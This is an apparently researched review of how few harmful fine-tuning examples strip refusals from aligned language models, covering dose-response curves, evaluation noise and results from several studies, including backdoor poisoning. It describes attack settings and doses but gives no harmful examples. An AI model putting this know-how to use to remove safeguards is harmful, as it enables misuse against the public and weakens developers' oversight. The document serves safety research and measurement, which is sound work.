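# How much harmful fine-tuning it takes to remove a language model's refusals

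## What safety collapse is and what is varied in the experiments

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It uses billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to assign a probability to every possible next token, and then chooses one. Developers who release a model as a chat assistant usually train it further to follow instructions and to refuse requests for help with things like fraud or malware. The result is called an aligned model. An aligned model can lose most of its refusals after a short round of the same kind of training on a few dozen harmful requests paired with answers that comply. This loss is called safety collapse, and since October 2023 researchers have tried to measure how it depends on the amount and kind of training.

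### How a model comes to refuse

A model trained only on web pages and books has no particular tendency to refuse. It continues a harmful question with whatever text is likely to follow. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, described three steps for changing this: supervised fine-tuning on written answers, training a reward model on human preferences, and reinforcement learning against that reward model. Meta followed the same outline for Llama 2 Chat, the open model used in many of the early collapse experiments, and documented the process in *Llama 2* (2023).

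In the supervised stage, also known as instruction tuning, Meta's annotators wrote both the prompts and the answers they wanted. They wrote helpful answers to ordinary prompts and refusals to safety prompts. In one published example, the user asks for a brutal roast with swearing, and the annotator's answer is a refusal that suggests constructive feedback instead. Meta stopped after collecting 27,540 annotations in total. Training then raised the probability of each answer given its prompt, without training the model to predict the prompt itself.

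Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, still describe safety alignment as fine-tuning on harmful queries paired with refusals. They add that the model learns "refusal triggers", wording in the training requests that comes to elicit a refusal, and that aligned models also refuse innocent requests because some of this wording is harmless. On this account, a refusal is a learned association between features of a request and a type of answer, and further training can weaken it like any other learned association.

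Preference training comes next. An annotator writes a prompt, sees two answers from different versions of the model and picks the better one. Meta used over a million such comparisons to train reward models, which give any answer a numerical score. The quantity minimised for each comparison is, in its basic form,

−log σ( r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r) )

where x is the prompt, y_c the chosen answer, y_r the rejected one, r the score, and σ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The quantity is small when the chosen answer scores well above the rejected one. Because helpfulness and safety sometimes pull in opposite directions, Meta trained a separate reward model for each. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the chat model towards answers with high scores, and Meta repeated the cycle through five successive versions as new comparisons came in.

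### The fine-tuning loss

Fine-tuning an aligned model repeats the supervised stage with somebody else's examples. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write the procedure as a search for the change in the weights that minimises

Σᵢ −log p( aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ ; θ + Δθ ),  for i = 1, …, m

Here m is the number of training examples, and i is the index of an example. Each prompt consists of a system prompt sᵢ, which is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, and the user's request uᵢ. The model is trained to produce the answer aᵢ. The weights of the aligned model are θ, and fine-tuning changes them by Δθ. The probability that the fine-tuned model assigns to aᵢ given the prompt is p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ). The negative logarithm of this probability is a penalty that grows as the probability falls. With natural logarithms, the penalty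 is about 0.1 for a probability of 0.9 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The loss is the sum of these penalties.

An aligned model gives a compliant answer to a harmful request a low probability, so a harmful example starts with a high loss. The loss formula has no term for refusals. They become less likely because the probabilities of all possible answers to a request add up to one, so raising the probability of the compliant answer lowers the total for the others. In *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026), a study of models that write code, harmful fine-tuning cut the probability that an answer opens with a refusal from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07 across five models. The study also applied the logit lens, which translates an intermediate layer's state into token predictions, to Llama 3.1 8B. At the first positions of the answer, the later layers of the aligned model predicted refusal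 words. After harmful fine-tuning, they predicted words of assent and code.

This explains why the model complies with the requests in the training set, but not the more important finding that it also begins to comply with harmful requests it never saw in training, while its other abilities stay much the same. In *Shadow Alignment* (2023), Yang, Wang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B Chat on 100 harmful examples, and its average score over six benchmarks of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and reading went from 55.8 to 55.1. Qi and his co-authors concluded in a Stanford HAI policy brief, *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), that the training uncovers behaviour the guardrails had held back rather than adding new behaviour. The small size of the training sets supports that interpretation, since a handful of examples can hardly teach a model the content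 of answers on many unrelated subjects.

### Examples, batches, steps and epochs

Training software does not usually process the whole set at once. It takes a batch of examples, computes in which direction each weight should move to lower the loss on that batch, and moves the weights a little way. One such update is a step. The learning rate scales how far the weights move in a step, and an epoch is one complete pass through the training set. Hence

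steps = examples × epochs / batch size

Suppose a training set has 200 examples and the batch size is 20. One epoch then takes 10 steps, and three epochs take 30. If the examples don't divide evenly into batches, the last, incomplete batch usually counts as a full step, so the number of steps in each epoch is rounded up. This rounding matters for small sets. Yang and colleagues report a batch size of 128 for a set of 100 examples, so each epoch is a single step. The 25 epochs they gave their smaller models therefore come to 25 steps, while the unrounded formula would give about 19.5.

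With epochs and batch size fixed, the number of training steps rises with the number of examples, which makes the experiments harder to interpret. Qi and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B Chat on 10 harmful examples for five epochs with a batch size of 10, which makes five steps. At the same settings, their run on 100 examples took 50 steps. The second model saw ten times as many distinct examples but also received ten times as many updates, so comparing the two runs can't show which of these caused any difference in refusals. To separate them, an experimenter has to hold the number of steps fixed while changing the number of examples, or the reverse. The number of steps also doesn't fully measure the amount of training, because 30 steps at a high learning rate can move the weights much further than 30 steps at a low one.

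Full fine-tuning can change every weight. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, keeps the original weights fixed and trains pairs of small matrices whose products are added to them. The inner dimension of each product, called its rank, limits how many independent directions the change can have.

### Who can fine-tune a model

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights can train it further, with any data and any settings. Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen are families of open-weight models, which anyone may download. People without the hardware can rent it, for example from Google Cloud, whose *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers models from all three families, including Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.8. Depending on the model, the service supports LoRA, full fine-tuning or both.

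The other group is customers of fine-tuning services, who upload examples while the developer keeps the weights, runs the training and returns access to the changed model. OpenAI opened such a service for GPT-3.5 in August 2023. By the following April, thousands of organisations had trained hundreds of thousands of models with it, according to OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* (2024). OpenAI is now closing the service. According to its *Deprecations*, organisations new to fine-tuning lost access on May 7, 2026, and existing customers cannot start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Google still offers fine-tuning for closed models, and Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* uses Gemini 3.5 Flash as its example.

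A fine-tuning service can screen uploaded data and restrict the settings, which a publisher of open weights cannot do after release. Customers' control over the settings varies by service. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023, they could choose only the number of epochs. Google's customers can also set a learning-rate multiplier and the "adapter size", which governs how many parameters the job trains. The Stanford HAI brief argued that such services bring the risk of closed models much closer to that of open ones, and recommended that policymakers rely less on the distinction. It cited evidence that a small upload had removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals about as readily as Llama 2's. OpenAI's withdrawal limits how widely that argument applies in practice, but doesn't change the technical point.

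Ordinary customisation also uses small datasets. Google Cloud advises customers to supply at least 100 to 500 examples for best results. The harmful training sets in the collapse experiments are often no larger than that, and sometimes contain only 10 examples.

### Where the question arose

In October 2023, Qi and colleagues reported collapse after training on 10 to 100 harmful examples, and Yang and colleagues reported it after training on 100. Both teams contrasted these small sets with the effort that had gone into alignment. Yang and colleagues list 0.1 million safety examples for Llama 2 Chat, a thousand times their own 100. Qi and colleagues give a looser figure for alignment, thousands or millions of data points.

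The ratio of a thousand to one is best read as an order of magnitude. *Llama 2* reports 27,540 written annotations and about 1.4 million comparisons, and both counts mix helpfulness with safety. The units also differ, since a comparison between two answers is not equivalent to a worked example of one. The ratio also compares the data developers used with the data attackers needed, and developers may have used far more than the refusals alone required. Only an experiment that measures removal and restoration on the same model, in the same units, can show how much the two differ.

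Researchers still use the small dose as a test. *RefusalGuard* (2026), which proposes a fine-tuning method that preserves refusals, trains its models on just 10 harmful examples and describes this as a deliberately demanding setting.

### Effect against dose

A result such as "100 examples remove the refusals" is one point on a dose-response curve. Toxicologists plot such a curve by giving different amounts of a poison and recording the effect of each, often as the share of animals affected. In this report, the dose is the amount of harmful training, counted in distinct harmful examples unless another unit is named. The response is the share of harmful test requests that the model used to refuse and no longer does.

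Three features describe such a curve. The threshold is the smallest dose whose effect is distinguishable from measurement noise, the half-effect point is the dose that produces half of the largest effect, and the plateau is the range where increasing the dose changes nothing. For example, a hypothetical model might refuse 96% of harmful requests before any harmful training, 95% after 5 examples, 50% after 20, 4% after 80 and still 4% after 500. Its refusal rate falls by 92 percentage points in total, so the half-effect point is 20 examples, where the rate has fallen by 46 points. If a one-point drop is within the noise, the threshold is between 5 and 20 examples. The plateau begins at 80 examples or slightly fewer.

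If the researcher in this example had tested only 80 and 500 examples, the results would have shown only the plateau, and the half-effect point could have been anywhere below 80. Yang and colleagues had this problem with Llama 2 13B Chat, because the smallest dose they tried, 50 examples, already removed nearly all refusals. Many reports that a given number of examples "suffices" are likewise upper limits on the number needed.

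Counting harmful examples describes a dose less fully than weighing a poison does, because showing a model ten examples once is a different treatment from showing it the same ten twenty times. Experimenters therefore vary several inputs besides the number of distinct examples. They change the training budget through epochs, batch size and learning rate, and they change the LoRA rank, which restricts the form the update can take. They also mix in benign examples, which lowers the harmful fraction of the set even if the number of harmful examples stays the same. Finally, they train on some categories of harm and test on others to see how far the loss of refusals spreads. A half-effect point holds only for the values of the other inputs used when measuring it.

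Researchers all count lost refusals, but in different ways. Some record whether the model declined. Others record whether the answer was harmful, which is a stricter test because a model can stop refusing and still give a useless answer. Qi and colleagues, for instance, had GPT-4 grade each answer from 1 to 5 and counted only the fives towards their harmfulness rate. That rate can be much lower than the share of answers without a refusal, even for the same model after the same training.

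## How lost safety is measured, and how noisy the measurements are

To measure each point on a dose-response curve for safety collapse, experimenters send the fine-tuned model a fixed list of harmful requests and label each answer as a safety failure or not. The list and the labelling method differ between research groups, and the results depend on both.

### Labelling an answer

The simplest method is phrase matching. A program searches each answer for stock refusal phrases, such as "I cannot", and counts the answer as a safety failure if it finds none. This takes almost no compute, but it misses refusals worded in unexpected ways and doesn't check whether the answer contains anything harmful.

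Qi and colleagues gave their GPT-4 judge the usage policy, the request, the answer and a scoring guide. They report both the average score and the harmfulness rate, which is the share of answers that scored 5. A model whose answers all scored 4 would have a high average but a harmfulness rate of zero.

Other researchers fine-tune a smaller model only to label answers. SORRY-Bench, a test set of 440 harmful requests, comes with a classifier trained on 2,640 answers that people had marked as fulfilling or refusing the request. Meta's Llama Guard 3 marks answers as safe or unsafe against a list of hazards. Their labels aren't interchangeable, because the SORRY-Bench classifier labels compliance and Llama Guard 3 labels harm.

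Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, combined refusal and usefulness in a single score:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 if the model declined and 0 otherwise. An evaluator model rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the program rescales these ratings to between 0 and 1. A completely useless answer therefore scores 0, the same as a refusal.

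A fine-tuned model might open its answer with "Certainly" and then write a paragraph of useless generalities. Phrase matching counts this as a failure. A StrongREJECT evaluator might rate it 1 out of 5 for specificity and 2 out of 5 for convincingness, which rescale to 0 and 0.25 and give a score of about 0.13. Qi and colleagues' judge would probably give it a middling score, which raises the average score but not the harmfulness rate. If the model answered every test request this way, the harmfulness rate would be zero even though phrase matching counted every answer as a failure.

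Souly and colleagues checked the automatic methods against people. Five paid labellers rated 1,361 answers from four models, and the researchers took the median rating as the truth. On a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1, the methods compared as follows:

| Method | Average bias | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | +0.48 | 0.58 |
| Qi and colleagues' GPT-4 judge | +0.21 | 0.26 |
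| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.09 |
| StrongREJECT, scoring guide | +0.01 | 0.08 |
| StrongREJECT, trained classifier | −0.02 | 0.08 |

Souly and colleagues were testing their own method, but the HarmBench classifier, which other researchers developed, did nearly as well. The bias of phrase matching depends on the answers in the sample. Souly and colleagues collected theirs with jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to get around refusals. Few jailbreaks worked on any one of three of the four models, which left many useless answers for phrase matching to miscount. A model may answer more competently after harmful fine-tuning, which would make the bias smaller. The figure for the GPT-4 judge is for its 1-to-5 score, not the stricter harmfulness rate.

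Different methods of labelling answers can give very different success rates. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested prompts rather than fine-tuning, but they faced the same labelling problem. In one set of 150 cases, the share labelled as successful attacks was 96.0% with phrase matching, 62.7% with a trained classifier, and 2.7% with a Qwen3 model following the StrongREJECT instructions. The researchers read 50 of the answers and found that 31 only restated the request. With a different type of prompt, the rate was zero with the classifier and 37.3% with the StrongREJECT criteria, so no fixed correction can convert one measure into another.

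### Test sets and sampling error

Studies in this literature often use one of four sets of requests. The last column gives the margin of error due to the number of requests alone, when a model fails on half of them.

| Test set | Requests | Coverage | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues' set, later named HEx-PHI | 330 | 11 categories of 30 | ±5.4 points |
| AdvBench | 520 | Machine-written, with much repetition | ±4.3 points |
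| StrongREJECT | 313 | 6 categories of at least 50 | ±5.5 points |
| SORRY-Bench | 440 | 44 categories of 10 | ±4.7 points |

Qi and colleagues based their categories on the usage policies of Meta and OpenAI. The categories range from malware and physical harm to political campaigning and tailored financial advice, so a single harmfulness rate averages over very different kinds of requests. They left out legal advice, medical advice and high-risk government decisions because the models mostly answered such requests already. Some test requests came from the same Anthropic collection as the harmful training examples. They made sure that no request appeared in both sets, but because of the shared source, the test partly measures how the loss of safety carries over to new requests of a familiar style.

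AdvBench is larger but less varied. Souly and colleagues counted 24 requests for bomb-making instructions among its 520. A model is likely to respond to near-duplicates in the same way, so the set contains fewer than 520 independent tests and the true margin is wider than the table shows. Nguyen and colleagues used a subset of 50 requests without the duplicates, and its margin is about ±14 points.

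For StrongREJECT, Souly and colleagues kept only requests that current models from the major providers refused, that had checkable answers, and that a person with internet access could answer well within an hour. A high score therefore shows that a model is willing and reasonably competent, but not that it has rare or dangerous expertise.

The margins come from the usual approximation for a proportion:

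p ± 1.96 × √( p(1 − p) / n )

where p is the measured rate and n the number of requests. With 330 requests and a rate of 50%, the square root is 0.0275, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.054, or 5.4 percentage points. At a rate of 80% the margin shrinks to 4.3 points. For a single category of 30 requests it is as wide as 18 points at a rate of 50%, which is a serious handicap for anyone comparing kinds of harm.

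Qi and colleagues measured a harmfulness rate of 80.3% for Llama 2 7B Chat after training on 50 harmful examples and 80.0% after training on 100. The difference is one request out of 330 (265 versus 264), which is too small to be meaningful. A real rise or fall of a few points could also go undetected in these data.

The formula doesn't work near zero, where experimenters look for the threshold dose. If a model fails on none of 330 requests, the formula gives a margin of zero, but the true failure rate could be as high as about 0.9%. In the same experiment, the harmfulness rate before fine-tuning was 0.3%, or one request out of 330.

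### Variation between repeat runs

Sampling error covers only the chance involved in which requests are in the test. Training is also partly random, because a number called the seed determines choices such as the order of the examples, and two runs that differ only in their seeds end with different weights. Decoding, the step in which the model picks each token, adds more randomness unless the experimenter sets the temperature to 0, which makes the model always pick the most probable token. Qi and colleagues set it to 0, but this doesn't reduce the variation between training runs.

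Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) measured these effects for the National Research Council Canada in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. They trained two models, Llama 3.2 1B and Mistral 7B v0.3, on each of two general-purpose question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, which contained no harmful examples and were each cut to 14,624 pairs. They ran every combination with five seeds and saved the model after each of five epochs, which gave 100 checkpoints. Training the Llama model on answers it had written itself gave another 50. They tested the models on the 440 SORRY-Bench requests and used the benchmark's classifier to find the share that each model fulfilled.

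Fine-tuning raised this share substantially in all four combinations of model and dataset, whatever the seed, but the size of the increase varied between seeds. In the worst case, Llama after four epochs on Dolly, the rates for the five seeds ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 at a temperature of 0.7, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. The choice of requests can't explain this difference, because every run used the same ones. A researcher who trained only one model would not have seen it.

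Repeating the test on an unchanged model at a temperature of 0.7 also gave varying results, and they generally varied more after fine-tuning than before. In one example, a model rebuked the user on one attempt and complied with the same request on another. Raising the temperature from 0 to 0.7 increased the average rate of harmful responses for the Llama models, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that comparing one run at each temperature could have shown a decrease. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. With longer training, the rate either rose or stayed at its already elevated level.

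Fraser and colleagues used the self-written answers to test whether the damage came from the data or from fine-tuning itself. Training on them did far less harm than training on the original human-written answers to the same questions. One version made the model slightly safer after one epoch, but safety later fell a little below its starting level. This suggests that the content or format of the data was the main cause, at least for the small Llama model.

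A Google moderation tool also scored the toxicity of answers to hate-speech requests. As fine-tuning went on, the Llama model trained on Dolly fulfilled more requests, but the average toxicity of its answers hardly changed. The Mistral model's answers became more toxic on average, and their toxicity varied more. Counting fulfilled requests would not show this difference.

In a smaller experiment on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, measured harmfulness fell after fine-tuning, and Fraser and colleagues suspected that OpenAI's service applied its own safety measures. OpenAI also flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of the test requests, and the researchers dropped ten of those requests from the test set. Results from a closed service may therefore reflect the provider's safeguards as much as the training data.

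The study used small models and benign data, so its nine-point spread can't serve as an error bar for training on 50 harmful examples. Results could well vary more on the steep part of a dose-response curve, where a small change in the weights may turn many refusals into compliance, and less on a plateau near 100%.

### Damaged models

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, members of the same Canadian group then asked whether fine-tuned models were still useful (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026). They argue that many safety experiments use arbitrary training settings. They recommend choosing settings as a practitioner would, by how well the model learns its intended task, and measuring safety at those settings. The team fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen models on five benign datasets and tested them on 1,840 harmful requests from four sources.

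The conclusions depended on both the classifier and the test set. For models trained on Alpaca, the compliance rate measured by the SORRY-Bench classifier was generally higher than the harmfulness rate measured by Llama Guard 3, because some answers complied without being dangerous. For the smallest model, the two rates moved in opposite directions as training continued. After training on school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B had a much lower harmfulness rate than the starting model on the SORRY-Bench requests, but a higher one on requests selected for clearly malicious intent.

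The clearest errors came from models that had learned to answer in a single letter or word. Two of the datasets consist of multiple-choice or true-or-false questions, and some models trained on them answered harmful requests in the same way. Llama Guard 3 labelled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter gives no harmful help. For Qwen3 4B trained on the multiple-choice science questions, the measured harmfulness rate rose from 27.0% before fine-tuning to 48.7% at the most accurate checkpoint. Part of that increase may well reflect incoherent answers rather than lost safety. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend always reporting the perplexity of the answers, which measures how improbable the text is according to another language model and tends to be high for incoherent writing.

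The same damage can also make a model look safe. StrongREJECT scores both incoherent answers and refusals as 0, so a model wrecked by training may score as well as one that still refuses. When more epochs of benign training didn't raise the harmfulness rate further, Qi and colleagues suspected that the model had overfitted, adapting so closely to its training set that it also became worse at producing harmful answers. On a dose-response curve, such damage could look like a plateau, or even like a recovery of refusals at high doses.

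Halloran (2026) measured both refusal and ability in *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models*. After fine-tuning on data that included harmful examples, Llama 3.1 8B refused 24.9% of StrongREJECT requests, down from 98.4%. Its score on a test of following instructions fell from 79.9 to 30.9, and its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 68.3 to 58.1. After similar training, the refusal rate of a reasoning version of Qwen3 4B fell from 81.2% to 34.8%. But on a separate test of help with cyber attacks, the share of its answers that would have helped also fell, from 80.5% to 60.1%. Counting only refusals would therefore have overstated how useful this model had become to a cyber attacker. Harmful fine-tuning does not always do this much damage to ability. Yang and colleagues found almost no loss of general ability after training on 100 harmful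 examples.

### Comparing curves from different papers

Two dose-response curves are comparable only if the researchers labelled answers the same way. A different measure can change both the height of the curve and the dose at which collapse appears. Suppose a model stops using refusal phrases after 20 harmful examples but gives usable answers only after 60. The half-effect point would be somewhere below 20 with phrase matching and higher with StrongREJECT, even for the same model and training.

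Comparing results also requires the same test set and the failure rate before fine-tuning. One of Halloran's reasoning models refused only 39.3% of the StrongREJECT requests before fine-tuning, far fewer than Llama 3.1 8B did. A low refusal rate afterward would therefore be weak evidence of how much the training had changed the model's refusals.

Distinguishing small differences from chance requires runs with several seeds. In Fraser and colleagues' worst case, five runs spanned nine points, which suggests a standard deviation of roughly four points. With that much noise, two single runs would have to differ by about 11 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. If each figure were the average of five runs, a difference of about 5 points would be enough.

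Finally, experimenters should test ordinary abilities at each dose and read a sample of the answers, since a broken model can be scored as either safe or unsafe. They should also include harmless requests because, as Fraser and colleagues point out, a model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score. This matters especially when researchers train refusals back in, which can make the model refuse too much.

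## How many harmful examples it takes

Two experiments from October 2023 were the first to plot how much safety a model loses as the number of harmful examples increases. In both, a few dozen examples removed most refusals, and larger training sets had little further effect. Later researchers have tested newer models, mostly with either 10 examples or at least 100. The curves and baselines discussed here have no measurements between 0 and 10 examples, where much of the loss occurs.

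### The curves of 2023

Qi and colleagues tested the open model Llama 2 7B Chat and OpenAI's closed model GPT-3.5 Turbo. They drew sets of 10, 50 and 100 harmful examples, read every example to confirm it was harmful, and trained each model on each set for five epochs. They used a short system prompt to instruct the model to carry out users' instructions. They used the same prompt when they tested the original models, so it can't explain the difference in results before and after fine-tuning. They then measured the harmfulness rate on their 330 test requests.

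To plot their curve, Yang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B Chat on sets of 50, 100, 500 and 2,000 examples. They tested the resulting models on 200 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware, three categories they had kept out of every training set. Models sometimes opened with a refusal and then answered anyway, so the researchers filtered the answers with rules and then checked the rest by hand. They sampled answers to the test three times and reported the average violation rate, the share of questions on which the model broke its safety rules.

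The table shows the harmfulness rate for the two models that Qi and colleagues tested and the violation rate for Llama 2 13B Chat, all in per cent. A dash means the researchers did not test that number of examples.

| Harmful examples | Llama 2 7B Chat (harmfulness rate) | GPT-3.5 Turbo (harmfulness rate) | Llama 2 13B Chat (violation rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 |
| 10 | 50.0 | 88.8 | – |
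| 50 | 80.3 | 87.0 | 93.0 |
| 100 | 80.0 | 91.8 | 99.5 |
| 500 | – | – | 100.0 |
| 2,000 | – | – | 100.0 |

All three curves rise steeply and flatten early. GPT-3.5 Turbo came within three percentage points of its highest rate after 10 examples, in a training run that cost less than $0.20. Its dip from 88.8% to 87.0% is a difference of six of the 330 requests, which is within sampling error. Llama 2 7B reached its plateau between 10 and 50 examples. Llama 2 13B gained another 6.5 points between 50 and 100 examples, but only half a point after that. Qi and colleagues reported the same figures in the 2024 peer-reviewed version of their paper.

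These data show only roughly how many examples produce half the maximum effect. The harmfulness rate of Llama 2 7B rose by at most 80 points, and 10 examples raised it by 49.7, so half the effect takes about 10 examples or slightly fewer. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number is below 10, probably well below. For Llama 2 13B, it could be anywhere below 50.

Llama 2 7B's half-effect point is somewhat lower when measured by average score than by harmfulness rate. On the judge's scale from 1 to 5, the model's average rose from 1.06 before training to 3.58 after 10 examples, 4.52 after 50 and 4.54 after 100. Ten examples therefore produced 72% of the full rise in the average score, compared with 62% of the rise in the harmfulness rate. After 10 examples, half the answers scored below 5. Those answers averaged about 2.2, so at most two in five of them can have scored 4. The model was fully complying with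 about half the requests and still refusing or hedging on many of the others.

The plateau is about 80% for Llama 2 7B and nearly 100% for Llama 2 13B, but the difference may have little to do with the models. Yang and colleagues also had two annotators grade how harmful the 13B model's test answers were after it was trained on 100 examples. They rated 76% extremely harmful (the highest of five grades), 18% very harmful, and 6% moderately harmful or less. If only the highest grade counted, as in the harmfulness rate, the 13B model would have scored 76% instead of 99.5%. That would put the two models close together, though the test questions and judges still differ.

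Yang and colleagues also measured the model's helpfulness with TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods. The score fell as the number of harmful examples grew, though they considered the loss at 100 examples insignificant. Going from 100 to 2,000 examples lowered the score further but barely changed how often the model complied with harmful requests.

Yang and colleagues also tested 100 examples on seven other configurations of model family and size, including Falcon, InternLM, Baichuan 2 and Vicuna models. Across the eight models, violation rates were between 0% and 25.5% before training and between 98.0% and 99.5% afterwards. The models' developers had used very different amounts of safety data, from 70,000 to 200,000 examples where they list a figure. These results don't show whether more safety data raises the dose needed for collapse, because every model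 had reached its ceiling at 100 examples. A model with a half-effect point of 5 examples would look the same at this dose as a model with one of 40.

### Newer models

In *Safety at One Shot*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) removed models' refusals so that they could study how to restore them. They tested the models on the same 330 requests as Qi and colleagues, but used the HarmBench classifier to label each answer as harmful or not. The table gives the attack success rates, in per cent, after training on purely harmful data.

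| Model | Before training | 100 examples | 500 examples | 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.5 | 95.5 | 98.5 | 99.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 23.6 | 98.5 | 99.1 | 100.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.1 | 98.8 | 99.1 | 100.0 |

All three models were on or very near the plateau at 100 examples, though the rate for Llama 3.1 8B rose by about four percentage points, or 13 requests, between 100 and 1,000 examples. Smaller differences mean little, because Zhang and colleagues report 98.8% for Qwen2.5 7B after 100 examples in one comparison and 98.0% in another.

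They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the April 2025 version of GPT-4.1 on 100 harmful examples, which raised the attack success rate from 0.0% to 96.4%. This closed model was therefore no better protected against 100 examples than the GPT-3.5 Turbo of the 2023 experiment, which was almost two years older.

Both studies fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on 100 harmful examples. Zhang and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 95.2%, while Qi and colleagues found a harmfulness rate of 80.0%, so the result depends on more than the number of examples. Different labelling probably explains part of the gap, because the classifier can count an answer as harmful that the GPT-4 judge would have scored 4. Differences in training may explain the rest, but Zhang and colleagues do not state the number of epochs or the learning rate they used to remove refusals, so the two causes can't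 be separated.

The best evidence on how 10 examples affect newer models comes from *RefusalGuard*, which compares its protective method with ordinary LoRA training. It fine-tuned the unprotected models on 10 synthetic harmful examples, then tested them on three sets of harmful requests. The attack success rates for these models, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | AdvBench | DirectHarm4 | JailbreakBench |
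|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 72.3 | 70.6 | 78.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 67.5 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 74.0 | 72.0 | 79.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.5 | 69.0 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 71.0 | 69.5 | 76.0 |

Ten examples removed most refusals in all five models. The figures are probably less exact than they look, since those for every model except the smallest are multiples of half a percentage point. In both the Gemma and Qwen families, the larger model had slightly lower rates, by 2.5 to 4 points depending on the test. Differences between training seeds could easily produce a gap this size, so it is only weak evidence that larger models are more resistant.

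There is less evidence on models above 14 billion parameters. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 2 models of 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters on 100 harmful examples each, then used all three as the corrupted models in their restoration experiments. This suggests the 70B model lost its refusals too, but because they trained it on only one number of examples, we can't tell whether fewer would have been enough.

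*RefusalGuard* and *Safety at One Shot* both tested Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Across the two studies, attack success rates were roughly 70% to 80% after 10 examples and above 95% after 100. This resembles the curve for Llama 2 7B, which lost most of its refusals in the first 10 examples and the rest by 100. The studies used different examples, test requests and labelling, so their combined results don't form a proper curve. Still, half of the largest effect would be an attack success rate of about 50% for the Llama model and 56% for the Qwen model, and both were clearly above that after 10 examples. Both models therefore probably reached half the effect with fewer than 10 examples, and these results don't indicate that newer alignment training has raised the number needed.

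Both studies propose remedies, and a remedy looks most impressive against a severe collapse, so the researchers had a reason to choose training settings that caused one. Their results are good evidence of what 10 or 100 harmful examples can do, but weaker evidence of what the same number would do under settings chosen for another purpose.

### Models that proved harder to change

Experiments differ on which models need more harmful examples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes experiments with backdoors, in which a model learns to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contains a trigger. GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more harmful examples than Llama 3.1 8B to reach a high attack success rate. In the 2023 experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals collapsed after fewer harmful examples than Llama 2 7B's.

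The two results are compatible, because the Llama models are different and a backdoor requires the model to learn when to comply as well as how. But they make it hard to treat the required dose as a fixed property of a model. *Poisoning Attacks* lists possible explanations for the higher dose, including the use of LoRA in OpenAI's service, a different learning rate or schedule, and model size. Since OpenAI doesn't publish these details, outsiders can't tell which matter.

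*The dark deep side of DeepSeek* (2025) compares two open models after harmful fine-tuning in the same configuration. The attack success rate rose from 2% to 96% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and from 8% to 78% for Mistral 7B, which does not. The 78% is probably not an upper limit for Mistral 7B, since Zhang and colleagues reached 98.5% with a Mistral 7B model after 100 examples. The comparison can't show that reasoning models in general are easier to change, because the two models differ in much more than whether they reason.

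After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, none of the unprotected models that Qi, Yang, Zhang and their colleagues tested kept most of its refusals.

### Whether there is a threshold

A model might lose refusals gradually from the first harmful example onward, or it might hold out for several examples and then give way quickly. The 2023 curves fit both possibilities. For Llama 2 7B, the following formula describes a gradual loss:

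harmfulness rate = 0.3 + 80 × (1 − e^(−n/10.3))

Here n is the number of harmful examples, e is the base of natural logarithms (about 2.718), and the rate is in per cent. The values 80 and 10.3 are chosen to fit the data. The formula gives 50.0% at 10 examples, 79.7% at 50 and 80.3% at 100, all within one percentage point of the rates Qi and colleagues measured. It has no threshold, because each additional example removes about 9% of the refusals still to be lost. A single example would raise the harmfulness rate to about 8%, and five would raise it to 31%.

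Suppose instead that the rate stays at 0.3% up to five examples and then rises linearly to 50% at 10. This curve fits the measurements just as well. Training on five examples would distinguish it from the gradual curve, which predicts about 100 harmful answers to the 330 requests rather than one. A few runs with different seeds could detect a difference that large, even if the results were noisy.

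OpenAI's fine-tuning service requires at least 10 training examples, as Zhang and colleagues note, so researchers can't use it to make the missing measurements. Open models have no such minimum. Researchers have reported collapse after training on a single prompt.

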